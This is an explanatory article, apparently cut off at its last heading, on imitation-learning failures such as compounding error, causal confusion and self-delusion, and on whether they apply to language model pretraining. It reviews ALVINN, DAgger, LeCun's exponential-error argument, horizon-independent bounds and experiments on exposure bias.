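# Imitation learning failures and language model pretraining: compounding errors, causal confusion and self-delusion

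## In what sense is pretraining a language model a form of imitation?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. Engineers use it when a behavior is easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts out in much the same way. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly written by people. Both kinds of learner imitate the actions of a person or program called the demonstrator, such as a driver for a self-driving car or a writer for a language model.

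An imitator can do very well on recorded examples and still fail once it acts for itself. Research on driving, robots and games describes three such failures:

- Compounding error: an early mistake leads to situations in which further mistakes are likelier, so the total error grows.
- Causal confusion: the imitator relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it.
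- Self-delusion: the imitator treats its own action as evidence about a fact it never observed, as if a demonstrator who knew the fact had taken that action.

Predicting a writer's next word is formally nearly the same task as predicting a driver's next turn of the steering wheel. Whether language models share these failures depends partly on how similar the two tasks are.

### A van that learned to steer

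The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioral cloning, in which the learner trains to predict the demonstrator's action from each situation in the recording, treating that action as the correct output. An early case is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau trained it on about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour. The input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and the target was the person's steering direction at that moment. The network then drove on its own at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

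The network learned a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A rollout is the sequence a policy produces by acting, then acting again on the results. The network was trained on the situations the driver encountered, but its own rollouts could contain others. Pomerleau saw that a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so five minutes of good driving contain no example of a van that has drifted and has to get back. He therefore made 14 shifted and rotated copies of every image, as if the van stood elsewhere on the road, and used simple geometry to calculate the steering that would correct each one. No equally simple formula is known for the right way to continue a paragraph that has gone wrong.

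A second problem appeared on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in the direction it had been trained on, but swerved from side to side in the other direction, where the ditch was on the left. Its internal units detected the road itself only weakly and relied heavily on the ditch.

### The same form in text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats text generation as a decision process like the van's. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. Behavioral cloning in this process is next-token prediction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) likewise describes pretraining as behavioral cloning, with the logarithm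 of the probability as the measure of fit.

For a document of n tokens a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and a policy π, pretraining adjusts the model to raise the sum

log π(a₁) + log π(a₂ | a₁) + … + log π(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

added up over all documents. Each term is the log-probability that the model gave to the token the writer really used, given everything before it. Suppose a document has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The sum is then about −4.6, which is the logarithm of 0.01, and 0.01 is the product of the three numbers. So by predicting one token at a time, training in fact raises the probability of whole documents.

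Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, point out that maximizing this objective is equivalent to minimizing the divergence between the model's distribution and that of the training text. In the ideal limit of representative data and complete training, the model would give each continuation the probability with which people would write it. A true or well-written continuation would get the highest probability only if people write it most often, and the model would make typos and express misconceptions as often as people do.

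During training, the model always predicts the next token from the writer's text, which is called teacher forcing. If a biography says that Shakespeare died in 1616 and the model put most of its probability on 1661, the loss goes up, but the model still makes its next prediction from a text that says 1616. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) calls this a comfort zone, because the input returns to the true token however wrong the prediction was. In a rollout, each token the model picks is added to the context, and nothing corrects it. If the model picks 1661, it predicts all the later text from a context that says 1661.

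Researchers use the term "exposure bias" for this mismatch between training on human text and generating from the model's own text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) shows that teacher forcing and behavioral cloning are equivalent under a suitable choice of loss, so exposure bias is the same problem in text that made the van drift. As explained in *Generalization in Generation* (2019), teacher forcing's use of true contexts follows directly from maximizing the likelihood of the data, because the probability of a document is the product of each token's probability given the real tokens before it. A flexible enough model trained this way could match its training distribution exactly, but an imperfect one may behave badly on contexts it produced itself.

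The view of pretraining as imitation is now widely accepted. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) uses a single formal setting for language models that read their own output and robots that act in a room. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, call imitation learning the dominant way to understand language model training. Although the two problems have the same form, the size of the errors depends on the length of the rollout and on whether the model can represent its demonstrators exactly.

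### Reading a barometer and moving its needle

Causal confusion and self-delusion both depend on a distinction from the theory of causation between predicting an event and causing it. In the usual example, a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it. Low air pressure causes both, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) calls it a confounding factor, or confounder, meaning a common cause of two things that makes one look informative about the other.

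Now suppose somebody pushes the needle down by hand. *Causation and Manipulability*, a companion entry in the encyclopedia, explains that if the person sets the dial without regard to the air pressure, the dial's link with the storm disappears. For example, suppose pressure is low on 20% of days, storms follow 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others, and the needle tracks the pressure perfectly when left alone. Someone who sees a low reading should then expect a storm with probability 0.8. But pushing the needle down gives no information about the pressure, so the probability of a storm is the same as on any day, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

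The first figure comes from conditioning, written P(storm | needle low). The second comes from an intervention, written P(storm | do(needle low)), where "do" means that someone set the needle from outside, so its position is no evidence about its normal causes. Confounding doesn't harm prediction as long as the data keep arising in the same way, so the barometer still predicts storms well if nobody moves the needle.

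ALVINN was a neural network trained to steer by imitating a human driver. The course of the road determined both where the ditch appeared in the image and how the driver steered, so the ditch predicted the steering without causing it. Self-delusion occurs when a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model's own actions are interventions, and that a model which conditions on them as if they were observations will draw false conclusions. For example, a doctor who writes that a scan shows a fracture has normally looked at a scan, but a language model can write the same sentence when there is no scan. If it then conditions on that sentence as if a doctor had written it, it will wrongly treat it as evidence of a fracture.

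### Where the text and the van differ

| | ALVINN's van | Pretraining text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | A steering direction, on a continuous scale | One token from a fixed vocabulary |
| Effect of the action | Motion of a real vehicle, only partly predictable | The token joins the end of the text |
| Input to the learner | The current camera image | All the text so far, up to the model's length limit |
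| Data | About five minutes of driving | Trillions of tokens |
| Demonstrators | One driver at a time | Millions of writers |
| Questions to the demonstrator afterwards | Possible | Practically impossible |

Most of these differences favor the language model. It can produce exactly the token that a person would have written, whereas a steering angle is always slightly off. It also has no physics to learn, because the consequence of each action is known in advance. *PRISE* (2024), which applies next-token methods to robots, notes that a robot must handle high-dimensional images, while a language model's history consists only of past tokens. A huge corpus probably also contains some of the examples of recovering from mistakes that ALVINN's five minutes of driving lacked, since people correct themselves in forum threads and reply to other people's mistakes. It is hard to say how common these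 examples are relative to text from which an editor has removed the errors.

Seeing the full history helps the model less than it might seem to, because the history contains only the text and not what the writer saw, knew or intended. Sriraman and colleagues mention that robots have the same problem when the human demonstrator has more senses than the robot. Having millions of demonstrators makes the problem worse. Kang and colleagues describe a pretrained model as a mixture over authors whose beliefs, goals and moods are not recorded in the training data. The text so far narrows down who might be writing, often only slightly, and the model's prediction averages over the remaining possible authors.

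The clearest disadvantage of pretraining, shown in the last row of the table, is that the learner can't ask the demonstrator what to do in situations the recordings don't cover. Foster and colleagues call learning from a fixed set of recordings offline imitation. In online imitation, the learner acts and then asks the demonstrator what to do in the situations that result. Pomerleau could have done this by putting a driver back in the van, but nobody can ask the author of a 2009 forum post which word should follow a paragraph that a model wrote last night. A stronger model can serve as the demonstrator in later training, but the learner then imitates that model instead of the original writers.

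### Base models, assistants and agents

All of this describes a base model, which has only been pretrained. The products people use have also gone through post-training, which covers all later training. Part of post-training is still imitation, in which developers fine-tune the model on example answers with the same objective as before. Another part is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results, whether or not a person would have written them. An agent is a post-trained model that carries out tasks over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Besides the model's own tokens, an agent's environment adds web pages and error messages to the text, and their contents are not available to the model in advance.

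Evidence about base models therefore may not apply to assistants, or vice versa. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict the responses of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Post-trained models predicted these responses less well than their base models did in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people's responses.

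The difference in style is much larger. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and post-trained models continue the same human-written openings at matched lengths. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. The base figure makes those models look slightly better than they are, because Anand and colleagues had first filtered out degenerate base-model text, where one would look for compounding errors.

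Some of an assistant's flaws predate post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared models' answers with target frequencies. In all three families tested, the instruction-tuned models were further from the targets than their base models, and in the OLMo-2 series the distance grew with each stage of post-training. But the base models were also unreliable, and all of them failed to match the targets with five options.

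### What would count as a departure from human writers

A model that continues a text differently from its author has not necessarily made an error, since another author would also have continued it differently. Finding errors requires comparing the model's probability distribution over what comes next with the distribution of what people would write. Some differences between the two are random. The model gives slightly too much weight to one word and too little to another, with no pattern, and more data usually shrinks these differences. A systematic difference keeps the same direction over many samples and contexts. It is relevant to the three failures when it also follows the pattern that one of them predicts, for instance by growing as more of the context comes from the model itself.

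Kang and colleagues apply two tests of this kind. In the first, a model that has matched human writers should assign human text about the same probability, on average, as its own samples. A model can pass without matching them, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. Base models came close to passing, while instruction-tuned models gave much higher probability to their own text. The second test, MAUVE, scores the overlap between a collection of human texts and a collection of model texts from 0 to 1, and penalizes both what the model leaves out and what it adds. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of online conversation.

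Binz and colleagues also checked whether post-trained models predict people worse merely because they pick their top answer too consistently. If so, that answer would still match the most common human answer, and accuracy would stay level or rise. Accuracy fell, so reduced randomness cannot be the whole explanation.

The high MAUVE scores are good evidence that base models imitate people closely when writing a single conversational turn after a human-written exchange. They don't show that this holds over long rollouts, and Kang and colleagues report that base models can wander off topic and lose track of the speaker's state of mind over long contexts. Showing that this drift is a failure of imitation would require comparing how people and the model continue the same flawed, machine-written text, because people may also write badly after a bad opening.

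## Why do an imitator's errors compound, and must they in text?

Without Pomerleau's shifted images, ALVINN would have had no examples of how to recover from a steering error, so one error would have made another more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 how large the total loss from such errors can be. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates this result and proposes a remedy.

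### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task lasts T steps (the horizon), and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. The imitator's error rate ε is the fraction of steps on which it chooses differently from the demonstrator, measured in the situations the demonstrator encounters. By the theorem, the imitator's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε.

Until its first error, the imitator does exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it still faces the demonstrator's situations and the error rate ε still applies. The chance that it errs at some point in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After that error, its training gives no guarantee about its behavior, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 on each of the remaining steps, which number at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound T²ε.

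With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is T²ε = 10. If each error added cost only at its own step, the extra cost would be Tε = 0.1, a hundred times less.

The worst case can happen. Suppose the imitator errs only on the first step, in one rollout out of ten, and that this error puts it in a ditch for the rest of the rollout. Its average error rate is 0.1 / 100 = 0.001, and its expected extra cost is exactly 10. If the chance of a permanent error is instead 0.001 at every step, the expected cost is about 4.9, because later errors affect fewer steps. In both cases, doubling the horizon at the same ε roughly quadruples the cost. This growth must eventually slow because the total cost can't exceed T, and the bound is uninformative once T passes 1/ε, which is 1,000 steps here.

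Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen that is closer to text. A learner trains to predict the next output from the correct previous one, then runs on its own outputs. One slip makes every later output wrong until another slip happens to reverse it. If the chance of a slip is ε = 0.001 at each of T = 100 steps, the learner makes about 4.7 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 when the previous output is always correct.

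### DAgger: asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is a form of online imitation:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task. In some versions the demonstrator takes over at random for a share of the steps, and this share shrinks from round to round.
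3. For each situation that came up, the demonstrator provides the action it would have taken.
4. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The guarantee depends on how much damage a single mistake does. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε′ plus a constant, where ε′ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows with T instead of T². With u = 3 and ε′ = 0.001, the main term is 0.3 for 100 steps. If a mistake is irreversible,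 u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with T².

However, ε′ may be higher than ε, because one policy now has to handle both the situations the demonstrator encounters and those the learner's mistakes lead to. The proof also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, but a deep network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights.

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Behavioral cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never did after 15.

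In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from a good distance away, so its recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle from right next to it. More recordings didn't help. DAgger's policies learned to get unstuck because the planner supplied the correct actions for the situations they ran into. The best DAgger policy covered an average distance of 3,030 per stage, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

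The third test, on handwriting, is closer to language. The program read words letter by letter, using each letter's image and its own guess at the previous letter. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy, training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. DAgger's gain over training with the correct previous letter is modest, probably because the previous guess is only a small part of the program's input and each image adds new evidence. A language model writing a long continuation gets no new evidence from outside, so the small gain here doesn't show that errors compound only slightly in text.

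### LeCun's argument that language models are doomed

The best-known claim that errors must compound in text comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta. He presented it in March 2023 at *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. The claim is about autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, each conditioned on the ones before.

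If each token has probability p of keeping the answer within the set of correct answers, an answer of t tokens is correct with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, this is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun adds, in posts reproduced on the Japanese-language page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can make errors rarer but can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution requires models that are not autoregressive. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if 1% of tokens are wrong, and about every 700 if 0.1% are.

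The algebra is right, so the argument depends on its assumptions that every token has the same chance of error, independently of the others, and that no later token can repair a mistake. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). Some theoretical work still assumes that mistakes can't be repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of error under which later tokens never undo an earlier mistake, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) formalizes the argument for tasks with a single correct response, a condition that fits arithmetic better than essays.

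Errors don't compound in LeCun's formula, although people often treat it as a version of the quadratic bound. The error rate is 1% whether or not the earlier tokens were wrong. A typist who hits the wrong key 1% of the time also has a 37% chance of typing 100 characters without a slip, yet typists produce long correct documents because they fix their mistakes. A commenter called Razied, quoted in the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, gives an example of real compounding. A model analyzing a chess game writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain this mistake, so the model is now continuing text unlike its training data, and it chooses later moves as if the queen were gone.

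#### Can later tokens repair a mistake?

In the discussion below that post, the writer Gwern objected that models which reason in writing can notice and correct their own wrong answers. The probability of error therefore falls at some points in the text, which the formula doesn't allow.

Miranda suggests a simple alternative with two states, on track and off track, in which a model can return after going off. Suppose a model on track has a 1% chance per token of going off, and a model off track has a 5% chance per token of coming back. After 100 tokens it has about an 83% chance of being on track, and that chance stays about the same as the text gets longer. An outside checker can make recovery more likely. For example, the proof-checking program Lean rejects an invalid step, and the model can then try another. Miranda offers the two-state account as a hypothesis to test against success rates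 at different lengths, and the 5% is only an illustration.

A defender of LeCun could reply that a token followed by a successful correction never left the set of correct answers, because the model could still reach one. The formula then holds, but 1 − p includes only the mistakes that the model will never repair. The argument gives no reason to think that these make up anywhere near 1% of tokens.

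#### Are all tokens equally risky?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that every token has the same error rate. They argue that most tokens follow easily from grammar and nearby text, and that only a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, carry a significant risk of error. If an answer of n tokens has k key tokens, its chance of being correct is about (1 − e₁)ᵏ(1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where e₁ is the error rate on key tokens and e₂ is the much lower rate on the rest. With 1,000 tokens, 20 key tokens, e₁ = 0.01 and e₂ close to 0, this is about 82%, compared with 0.004% under a uniform rate of 1%.

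The conclusion depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the length of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If key tokens were always 9% of the text, the decay would still be exponential, but about eleven times slower. For the decay to be slower than exponential, k has to grow more slowly than the text, which they offer as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

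#### Drifting away from human text

Another comment in the LessWrong discussion makes a subtler argument that doesn't rely on factual errors. If a model's predictions differ from those of human writers by any fixed average amount per token, then the probability that people would write its text, divided by the probability that the model would, shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. The model therefore ends up with contexts unlike its training data, where it can produce sensible text only by generalizing.

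The post's author replied that a long text can be improbable as a whole and still make sense at every step. This seems right about quality, but the drift still affects whether the model is imitating people, even when the text is good.

A later comment in the same discussion predicts from this that a model's grammar should hold up at any length, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text, from which a model can learn to recover from its own. By the same reasoning, scientific papers should be harder, because their authors do most of their thinking in private and the published version shows few corrections.

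### When length carries no penalty

In 2024, Foster and colleagues posed a stronger challenge to the idea that errors must compound. They assume that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy and that training maximizes log-probability, as pretraining does. Under these assumptions, they bound how far the learned policy is from the demonstrator's over whole rollouts.

Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance. For two probability distributions P and Q over sequences s, it is the sum of (√P(s) − √Q(s))² over all possible sequences. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common. With probability at least 1 − δ,

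D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses among and n is the number of demonstrations. The horizon T doesn't appear. For example, if log(|Π| / δ) is 1,000 and there are a million demonstrations, D² is at most 0.002, whether each one has 100 tokens or 10,000. Any quality score between 0 and 1 can then be at most √0.002, or about 0.045, lower on average for the learner than for the demonstrator.

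The bound does not depend on the horizon because next-token training fits a distribution over whole documents, by raising their probability, and a rollout is a sample from that fitted distribution. The older proof started from an average error per step, and converting that into a statement about whole rollouts introduced the extra factor of T.

There is also a more intuitive explanation for a demonstrator that always takes the same action in the same situation. The demonstrator and imitator visit the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so the demonstrator's recordings are enough to estimate it.

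This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound, which holds ε fixed as the task gets longer. In the ditch example, ε was 0.001 and one rollout in ten went wrong, so with the same ε, a task twice as long can go wrong in two rollouts out of ten. Foster and colleagues show that a fixed number of demonstrations limits the share of failed rollouts regardless of the task's length. The expected loss then doesn't depend on length if a failed rollout loses one point in total, and it grows with T instead of T² if a failed rollout can lose a point at every step.

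The result also requires that |Π| not grow with the horizon. This is plausible when the same parameters choose the action at every step, as in the transformers behind today's language models. If each step had its own policy, log |Π| would grow with T, and so would the error bound. Writers are also less predictable than the deterministic demonstrators in the simplest version of the theorem. When demonstrators' actions vary, the guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times the data.

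Under these assumptions, DAgger loses much of its advantage. Foster and colleagues prove that no method that consults the demonstrator can do better in general without further assumptions about the set of policies. They also construct an exception, in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to copy but the right response to a mistake is simple. A learner that can consult the demonstrator needs to learn only that response.

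In their experiments, the imitator had the same architecture as the network it imitated, so it could represent that network's behavior. On a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's shortfall did not grow as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps. In the experiment closest to text, a small transformer learned to close sequences of three kinds of brackets in the right order, and a second transformer imitated it. But here the imitator's shortfall grew with the number of symbols it had to write.

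Foster and colleagues' explanation is that longer sequences require a more complex policy, so log |Π| is effectively larger. They show that the demonstrator network's weights grew with length, but this is only an indirect measure of complexity. The result is compatible with their theory but doesn't confirm it for text.

The bound also gives no useful number for a real language model. With 16 bits per parameter, a model of 100 billion parameters has a log |Π| of about 10¹². Ten trillion tokens, divided into documents of 1,000 tokens, make only 10¹⁰ documents. With these values, the formula gives a limit of about 200 for a distance that can't exceed 2. The reasoning about length still carries over to language models.

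### When the model can't represent the writers

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can represent the demonstrator exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that language models may well be misspecified, since a network of limited size has to represent the distribution of all the text on the internet. A small model trained on a larger one's output has the same problem.

Even then, some setting of the model comes closest to the demonstrator. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much further away the trained model can end up, and write the guarantee as

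D²(trained model) ≤ C × D²(best available model) + an error that vanishes with more data.

They call C the approximation factor and show that, for ordinary next-token training, it can grow in proportion to the horizon. Ignoring constants, if the best available model has a squared distance of 0.0001, training on sequences of 1,000 tokens can return a model with a squared distance of 0.1, however much data is used.

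An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that documents have 1,000 tokens and that training must choose between two models:

- Model A matches the writers perfectly on 99.9% of documents. On the other 0.1%, it gives every token half the probability it should have. This costs about 0.69 per token, or 690 for such a document, which averages out at 0.69 over all documents.
- Model B is very slightly wrong everywhere and loses 0.0005 per token, or 0.5 per document.

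Training selects model B over model A because B's average loss is lower. But A goes wrong in one document in a thousand, while B's small errors add up in every document. Over whole documents, B's squared distance from the writers is more than a hundred times A's.

The distance reflects any difference that can be detected statistically over a long document, even a slight excess of commas, so B isn't necessarily the worse writer. The result is stronger evidence that a model's text will diverge from its demonstrators' than that it will get worse.

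Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that fits the steps one after another, including any that minimizes a loss summed over tokens, has a worst case in which C grows at least in proportion to T. They call this the next-token prediction barrier. More data doesn't remove it, and the result even covers some methods that consult the demonstrator.

However, the proof uses a rather special case. Its policies share no parameters between steps, unlike a transformer's, and the best available model's squared distance is only 2⁻ᵀ. For 100 tokens, this is negligible even when multiplied by 100. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave a stronger construction as an open problem. Their result for ordinary log-probability training, which the example above illustrates, doesn't depend on the distance being so small.

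A different method, which compares the probabilities that pairs of models give to whole sequences, keeps C constant at any length. The training data therefore contain enough information to avoid the problem, but this method is far too slow to use. For a simplified class of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can do much better than the barrier if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Moderate gains are still possible. Learning the text in blocks of K tokens reduces the factor to about T/K in the case they analyze, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

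### Why robots have it worse

Errors can grow exponentially in a different setting, where actions are real numbers, such as a steering angle or the force in a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that on some of these tasks, the errors of any smooth, simple imitator grow over T steps at least as fast as 1.05ᵀ times its error in training, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

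Errors can compound in these tasks even though the systems are stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. This happens because the learner doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its actions. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator, and the recordings don't show which one the learner faces. A policy that copies one demonstrator closely can destabilize the other system, so that small errors lead to larger ones. In a simulation of such a task, applying no control at all eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy.

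Language models differ because tokens are discrete, so an imitator can match the demonstrator exactly. The results of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues depend on such matches. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example with continuous actions in which the average distance from the right action shrinks as 1/n, but the chance of an exact match remains zero. They note that for discrete actions, the error grows at most polynomially with the horizon.

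Robots can also avoid exponential error growth. Choosing several actions at once helped in the simulations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavioral cloning is enough if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose for the van.

### Which conditions does a language model meet?

| Condition | What can happen without it | A base model writing text |
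| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions are discrete | Exponential growth of errors | Meets it |
| The learner knows the effect of each action | A close copy of the demonstrator can destabilize the system | Meets it for plain text, but not when a tool or another person replies |
| The same parameters serve every step | The horizon penalty returns | Meets it |
| The model can represent the demonstrator | Distance from the demonstrator can grow in proportion to length | Meets it only approximately |
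| The recordings include recoveries | The learner has no examples of what to do after a mistake | Meets it for some kinds of text |

The fourth condition is the hardest to assess, since a close approximation may not be close enough over a long document. Suppose a model's average loss on human text is only 0.001 per token above the lowest possible. The excess adds up to 0.01 over ten tokens and to 1 over a thousand. When the model writes in place of a person, a standard inequality limits the drop in any quality score between 0 and 1 to about 0.07 for an excess of 0.01 and about 0.7 for an excess of 1. These are worst cases, and the actual drop may be close to zero if the differences between the model's text and human text are harmless. The excess for current models is unknown, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human text.

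The theory therefore gives little reason to expect the exponential collapse that LeCun predicted for language models. It does allow for a gradual drift away from human writing. This drift should be slower in models that predict human writing better, and faster in kinds of text that rarely show writers correcting their mistakes.

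## Do language models get worse when they continue their own text?

Around 2019, researchers began to measure how far language models drift from human writing. They used small models that wrote in the style of Wikipedia, and their first results conflicted.

### An early dispute over exposure bias

If a model writes badly because it is continuing its own text, it should write much better when it continues human text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this with a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more tokens from either the real article or the model itself, and then had it write another 20 tokens.

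The model continued its own text almost as well as it continued human text. Automatic scores for quality and variety were at most about 1% better after human text, and the gap did not clearly grow as the context got longer. Human raters, who scored quality from 0 to 5, gave an average of 3.61 after 60 tokens of human text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's own.

He et al. also compared the probabilities directly. This requires the true probability of each next word, which nobody knows for human text, so they used one network as the demonstrator and trained a smaller one, the imitator, on its output. The imitator's predictions were at most about 3% further from the demonstrator's when continuing its own text than when continuing the demonstrator's text.

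When the experimenters made the context much worse by shuffling the words of the human text, the quality score fell by 6% to 10%, but this drop shrank as the model wrote more. He et al. suggest that this ability to recover keeps errors from building up. They also argue that, because of the training objective, the contexts a model produces most often should be those common in its training data, which it has learned best.

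As they acknowledge, a model that ignored its context and picked words by overall frequency would show no gap on their test, so a small gap isn't evidence of good writing. The contexts were also short, covering only about a paragraph even in extra runs with 80 or 100 tokens.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* came to the opposite conclusion in 2022 with texts of up to 512 tokens. The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, stood in for the human writers. The error at each token is the divergence between the two models' predictions. Let ε be the average error per token on human text, and R(l) the total error over l tokens of the model's own text. If errors didn't accumulate, R(l) would equal lε. The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which the total exceeds this:

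100 × (R(l) − lε) / (lε).

For example, with ε = 0.1, a text of 500 tokens should have a total error of 50. If the total is 70, the excess is 40%. The measured excess depended heavily on how the experimenters chose each token from the model's probabilities:

| Choice of the next token | Excess accumulated error |
| --- | --- |
| Beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial texts | 70% |
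| Always the most probable token | 61% |
| Sampling from the most probable tokens that together hold 94% of the probability | 49% |
| Sampling from the model's own probabilities | 39% |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% |
| Sampling from flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% |

In one example, GPT-2 continued an article about a naval blockade in the American Civil War. When it chose the most probable token each time, it kept repeating the same sentence about the breaking of the blockade. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, doesn't detect this problem because it measures only how well the model predicts human text. Its correlation with the error per token on human text was 0.9997, but its correlation with the average error on the model's own text was only 0.40.

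The measured errors were far below Ross and Bagnell's worst case, although *Why Exposure Bias Matters* describes the growth of total error as nearly quadratic. At 512 tokens, the worst case is a total error of 512 times lε, while the measured totals were between 1.25 and 1.7 times lε. The two highest figures are also weak evidence about imitation, since a model that always takes the most probable token no longer follows the probabilities it learned. The 39% for plain sampling is the fairest estimate, though it depends on how well the second GPT-2 predicts what people would write after odd, machine-written text.

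Length explains part of the disagreement. If an excess of 39% builds up steadily over 512 tokens, it is only about 5% after 60 tokens, which isn't far from what He and colleagues measured. But they saw no upward trend even at 100 tokens, and steady growth should have produced one.

#### Audio tokens are less forgiving

The same mismatch did much more damage in a model that removes noise from speech. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) converted recordings into tokens and trained a network to predict the tokens of the clean recording. With one common tokenizer, EnCodec, the word error rate was 18.3% when the network received the correct earlier tokens and 37.5% when it used its own. Turning off teacher forcing for the last five rounds of training lowered the second figure to 24.0%.

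Della Libera and colleagues point out that such tokenizers need several tokens for each moment of sound, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong. With a tokenizer that mainly keeps the linguistic content, the error rate rose less, from 20.8% to 27.7%. Compounding probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the correct earlier tokens come from the clean recording and so contain information about the speech that the noisy recording lacks.

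### Keeping a running total

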